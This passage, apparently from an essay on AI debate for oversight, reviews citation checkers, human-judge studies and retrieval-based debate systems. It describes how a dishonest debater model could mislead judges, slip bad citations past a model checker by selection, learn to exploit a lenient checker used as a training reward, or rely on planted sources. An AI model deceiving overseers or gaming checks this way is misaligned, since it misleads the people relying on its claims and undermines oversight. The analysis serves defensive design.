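A citation can also credit a source that the model never opened. If a model reads a magazine article about an experiment and then cites the experiment, the citation suggests stronger evidence than the model has. In a small pilot, *The Interface Is Downstream* (2026) found that 20 of 33 citations had come through an intermediary like this. A reviewer could compare 28 citations with an excerpt from the credited source, which fully supported eight, partly supported eight and did not support twelve. The sample is tiny and depends on one reviewer's judgement, but the remedy takes little effort. The checker can fetch every document itself and accept a citation only to the document that supplied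 the claim.

Programs can also judge whether a source supports a claim, if the claim is narrow enough. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) rejects any claim without a precise reference, such as the sheet and cell of a spreadsheet, and fetches the cited item. To claim that one event came before another, for example, a model must cite exactly two recorded events, which a program can compare. Passing the check verifies a claim only if it states exactly what was tested. The system could verify that sales fell after a new manager arrived, but not that the manager was to blame. Most of what debaters want to prove is more like the second claim.

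Searching for contrary evidence matters more in an open collection than in a story. As the earlier calculation showed, three favourable quotations picked from ten passages should move a careful judge only to odds of 1.4 to 1. If a consultant had 100 passages of the same kind to choose from, three favourable ones would almost certainly exist whichever answer was right, so they should hardly move the judge. On most controversial subjects, the web contains at least 100 relevant passages.

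### A support checker is another judge

Programs can rarely judge whether a source supports a claim, so designers usually give that step to a language model. The model then acts as a second judge, which has a narrower question to answer than the debate's judge but can make the same kinds of error.

Leung and colleagues measured those errors for eight models on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited page. To set the correct labels, six models proposed a label for each pair, and a person reviewed every label and settled the disagreements. The most common fault was being too strict, and the models rejected between 18.3% and 47.0% of the citations that did support their claims. The table shows the models at the two ends of that range. Its rates for accepted bad citations are calculated from the models' published F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error.

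| Checker | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18.3% | about 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.0% | about 2.3% |

If an honest debater cites five pages that all support the claims, and the checker's errors are independent, GPT-5.4-mini would pass all five about 36% of the time and GPT-OSS-120B about 4%. A judge who treated every rejection as proof of dishonesty would turn against many honest debaters, as happened with the oracle in the limited-query experiment.

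The judge should also weigh the same label differently depending on which model produced it. A rejection by GPT-5.4-mini should divide the odds that a citation is good by 4.7, but a rejection by GPT-OSS-120B should only halve them. A pass from GPT-OSS-120B should multiply the odds by about 23, compared with about 6 for a pass from GPT-5.4-mini.

These odds hold only if nobody has chosen the citation to get past the checker. If 14% of bad citations pass, a debater who prepares 16 of them and submits the one the checker scores highest has about a 91% chance of getting one through. With a 2.3% pass rate, the chance is about 31%. The chances would be lower for similar citations, which would tend to pass or fail together. But a debater in training could learn what kinds of misstatement the checker misses. Leung and colleagues warn of the same danger when a checker supplies the training reward,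 since a model will learn to exploit a checker that accepts too much.

Their benchmark also suggests which kinds of false claim a debater might try. The models caught nearly all the claims that the researchers had reversed, but only about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, such as a finding credited to the wrong person, an understated effect or a mixture of true and false details. The researchers used a fixed list of 19 kinds of edit, whereas a trained debater could try any wording. The benchmark also consists of a single document, so the exact rates may not apply to other material.

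Paying for a better model doesn't clearly solve the problem. The most expensive checker cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences among all eight on factual support were within the margin of error. When the six labelling models disagreed about support, each matched the person's final decision only 43% to 67% of the time. Debaters are likely to dispute these same citations, so the checker will be least reliable on the ones the judge most wants checked.

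As with the oracle, it would help to show the judge the passage as well as the label. The opponent could then challenge a wrong label by pointing to the words the checker missed, and after hearing both sides, the judge would make the final decision about whether the passage supports the claim.

### People with opinions and debaters with sources

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate with cited sources on people who already had views about the subject. The researchers took 121 claims about COVID-19 from a dataset in which experts had compared each claim with journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers surveyed 650 people and chose 34 who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views.

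Each participant first judged a claim true or false. Then two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant. Participants could ask questions in both versions. The researchers gave the models relevant sources and asked for evidence-based arguments with proper citations. They mention no separate check on those citations in their main description of the protocol, so a participant who suspected a misleading one had to ask about it or, in a debate, hope that the opponent would object.

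The table shows how often judges were right over 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before | Debate, after | Consultancy, before | Consultancy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptical judges. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was smaller among sceptics because consultancy also made them more accurate, while it made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

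The danger of hearing only one side is clearest when the consultant was wrong. Judges held the wrong answer about 39% of the time before those sessions and about 63% afterwards. The paper's session counts show that false consultants changed the minds of about half the judges who had started with the right answer, and about 60% of the mainstream judges in that group. A broadly correct view of the pandemic evidently gave judges little protection against a well-presented false claim about a detail of it.

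Debate could also correct people who were confident and wrong, though not often. A third of the judges who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one after a debate, while 13.1% of those equally confident in the right answer switched to the wrong one. Consultancy corrected somewhat more of the wrong answers (41.9%), though the difference may be due to chance, and it overturned twice as many right ones (26.7%).

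Judges remained overconfident after both debate and consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Consultancy judges would have scored better, at 0.25, if they had reported 50% confidence every time.

AI judges given personas modelled on the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without personas. The researchers also tested AI judges on climate change claims, but all the results for people come from COVID-19 claims.

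About 30% of verdicts after debate were still wrong, more than twice the rate in Khan and colleagues' debates with checked quotations. The lack of a quotation checker may have contributed, but so may the judges' prior opinions and the harder subject. In one respect the COVID-19 test was easier than real fact-checking. The researchers chose the sources, so the debaters didn't have to find any and nobody could plant a false one.

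### Debaters that search for evidence

Several newer systems let the debaters search for their own sources. Their designers mostly want an accurate fact-checker and measure how often the final verdict matches an answer key. *Debating Truth* (2025), for instance, proposed debate because a single model often struggles with complex claims and many-sided online evidence. These tests can show that retrieval helps models reach the truth together, but they are weaker evidence about oversight, where the designer must assume that one debater has learned to mislead.

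In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ED2D, a system in which two teams of GPT-4o agents argue over whether a news claim is true or fake. ED2D picks out up to five important names or concepts from the claim and searches Wikipedia for them. A model then labels each passage as supporting, refuting or neutral, and the debaters draw on these passages midway through the debate. A panel of model judges scores both teams, partly on the reliability of their sources.

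ED2D was right on 77.9% of 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in the first half of 2025, compared with 74.1% for the same debate format without retrieval. On two other datasets, retrieval improved accuracy by 1.4 and 2.8 points. Retrieval helped more when a single model answered directly, raising its accuracy on the Snopes claims from 60.0% to 69.4%, but this was still lower than the accuracy of debate without retrieval.

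In ED2D, a prompt tells each agent which side to take, and nobody trains the agents to win. Han and colleagues also don't describe any step that checks what a debater says about a passage against the passage itself. Their experiment on readers suggests how much harm a mistaken but well-sourced debate could do. In it, 200 people judged claims unaided, after reading ED2D's verdict, debate and evidence, after reading the Snopes article, or after reading both.

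| What people saw | False claims that ED2D got right | False claims that ED2D got wrong | True claims that ED2D got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 63.6% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D's debate | 80.4% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| The Snopes article | 85.6% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

When ED2D was wrong, reading its debate made people about 17 points less accurate than they were with no help. The harm persisted when they could also read a correct article by a professional, although that article kept most people from accepting the error. Participants knew that some explanations might be unreliable and earned a bonus for correct answers.

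ED2D is right more often than it is wrong, so it would probably still help readers overall. For false claims, weighting the results by how often ED2D gets such claims right gives about 73% accuracy with its debates and 63% without them. This average is not very reassuring for oversight, where a dishonest system could choose when to be wrong. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the cited evidence from that of the verdict, because readers always saw both.

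Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues (2026), in *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification*, went further by restricting which evidence could enter the debate. Their system, PROClaim, searches a fixed collection of abstracts on COVID-19 from PubMed, a database of medical research. It runs separate searches for evidence that supports the claim and evidence that challenges it, and shows each side what the other has found. Each item then receives a weight

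w = r × c,

where r is its relevance to the claim and c its credibility, both between 0 and 1. The system admits items with a weight above 0.5, marks those between 0.1 and 0.5 as disputed, and discards the rest. A highly relevant abstract (r = 0.9) with doubtful methods (c = 0.5) gets 0.45, so it counts as disputed.

The thresholds are applied mechanically, but relevance and credibility are matters of judgement. If a poor source looked rigorous and got a credibility of 0.8, the same relevance would give it a weight of 0.72, and the system would admit it as ordinary evidence. The rule also screens only documents, so it doesn't stop a debater from misdescribing an abstract after the system has admitted it.

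During the debate, each side names a gap in its evidence and proposes a new search, and a model acting as the court refines it. Three other models then vote on the verdict. The majority verdict across three runs was right on 81.7% of claims, 10 percentage points more than an ordinary debate among models. Accuracy in single runs ranged from 79.0% to 95.0%, so a comparison based on one run could be badly misleading.

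Removing the repeated searches lowered accuracy by 7.5 points but made the judges agree with one another more often, apparently because they had all seen the same incomplete evidence. Choosing between the two versions by how often the judges agreed would therefore have favored the less accurate one.

When scoring, Chowdhury and colleagues count an inconclusive verdict as support for the claim, by analogy with a defendant who is innocent until proven guilty. This rule would be dangerous in oversight, because a dishonest debater wouldn't need any good evidence for a false claim as long as the collection held too little to refute it.

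Other systems apply the check later. In *Tool-MAD* (2026), one agent uses a document collection and another uses web search. Both are prompted to base their reasoning on the documents they retrieve, and they may conclude that the claim is true, false or impossible to settle. If they still disagree after the last round, a model judge reads the debate along with scores for how faithful each agent's answers were to its documents. The judge can consider these scores, but they aren't used to exclude anything. The design is also cooperative, since no agent has to defend an answer that its evidence contradicts.

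*Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) describes a stricter check on the summary that follows a debate. A model audits whether the evidence entails what the summary states, and a program blocks publication if its score is below 0.95. The system can try to repair the summary a limited number of times, and if every attempt fails, it publishes a report of the disagreement instead. The score still depends on a model's judgment. The evidence for the audit also includes the debate transcript, so a summary that repeated a fact invented by a debater might pass.

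### Poor and planted sources

Even a perfect support checker can't detect errors in the source itself. In an open collection, a dishonest debater can look for a page with a convenient mistake, or someone can write such a page on purpose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that researchers have manipulated fact-verification systems with planted evidence. Such an attack needs no false quotation, because the false statement is in the source.

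Accuracy figures for fact-checking systems often don't reflect this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) points out that the standard benchmarks supply clean and complete evidence, such as controlled Wikipedia text or selected scientific abstracts. Doing well on them shows that a system can read good sources, which is only part of what it would need to do in a debate with a dishonest opponent.

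The simplest defence is to agree on a fixed collection before the debate starts, so that neither debater can add a page and both can search all of it. Missing evidence also becomes more informative, because an honest debater who finds no support for the opponent's claim in a collection of suitable articles has grounds to say so. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that models need selected material even when they can reason at length and search the web.

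But whoever selects the collection also influences the verdict. PROClaim's abstracts stop in 2024, so a debater can't use them to show that a study published since then overturned an earlier one. Abstracts also leave out many of the details an opponent would need to expose a weak method. A collection limited to journals and official reports would have included Holt's report and might have excluded the pilot's own account.

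Rules about dates offer narrower protection. AVeriTeC, a benchmark of claims checked by professionals, uses only evidence published before the claim, mainly so that a system can't look up the published fact-check. In a debate, a similar rule would stop anyone from planting a page after learning the question, but someone who predicted the question could still plant one beforehand. The rule would also exclude honest corrections published later.

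A rule that requires several sources works only if the sources are independent. Suppose five newspapers report that Holt feared infection, and the odds of that explanation start out even. If each reporter had investigated separately, each report would double the odds, and together they would raise them to 32 to 1. If all five copied Holt's official report, they should count as one source and raise the odds only to 2 to 1. *The Interface Is Downstream* proposes records that would help, because they show who supplied a claim, which source gets the credit and how many steps lie between them. A program can follow links and compare wording, but it can't detect that two reporters spoke to the same person.

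An opponent can often expose an unreliable source better than any general rule can. An honest debater who knows the subject can point out that a study had no control group, that its authors withdrew it, or that the reporter relied on Holt. These objections need evidence too, so the protocol has to let debaters cite documents about a source as well as documents about the question. The judge may still have to decide between two accounts of a source's reliability without being able to investigate either. AVeriTeC allows verdicts of "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence", and a debate about open sources could allow both. Forcing the judge to choose between two answers gives the dishonest debater a chance to win when the available documents don't justify either.
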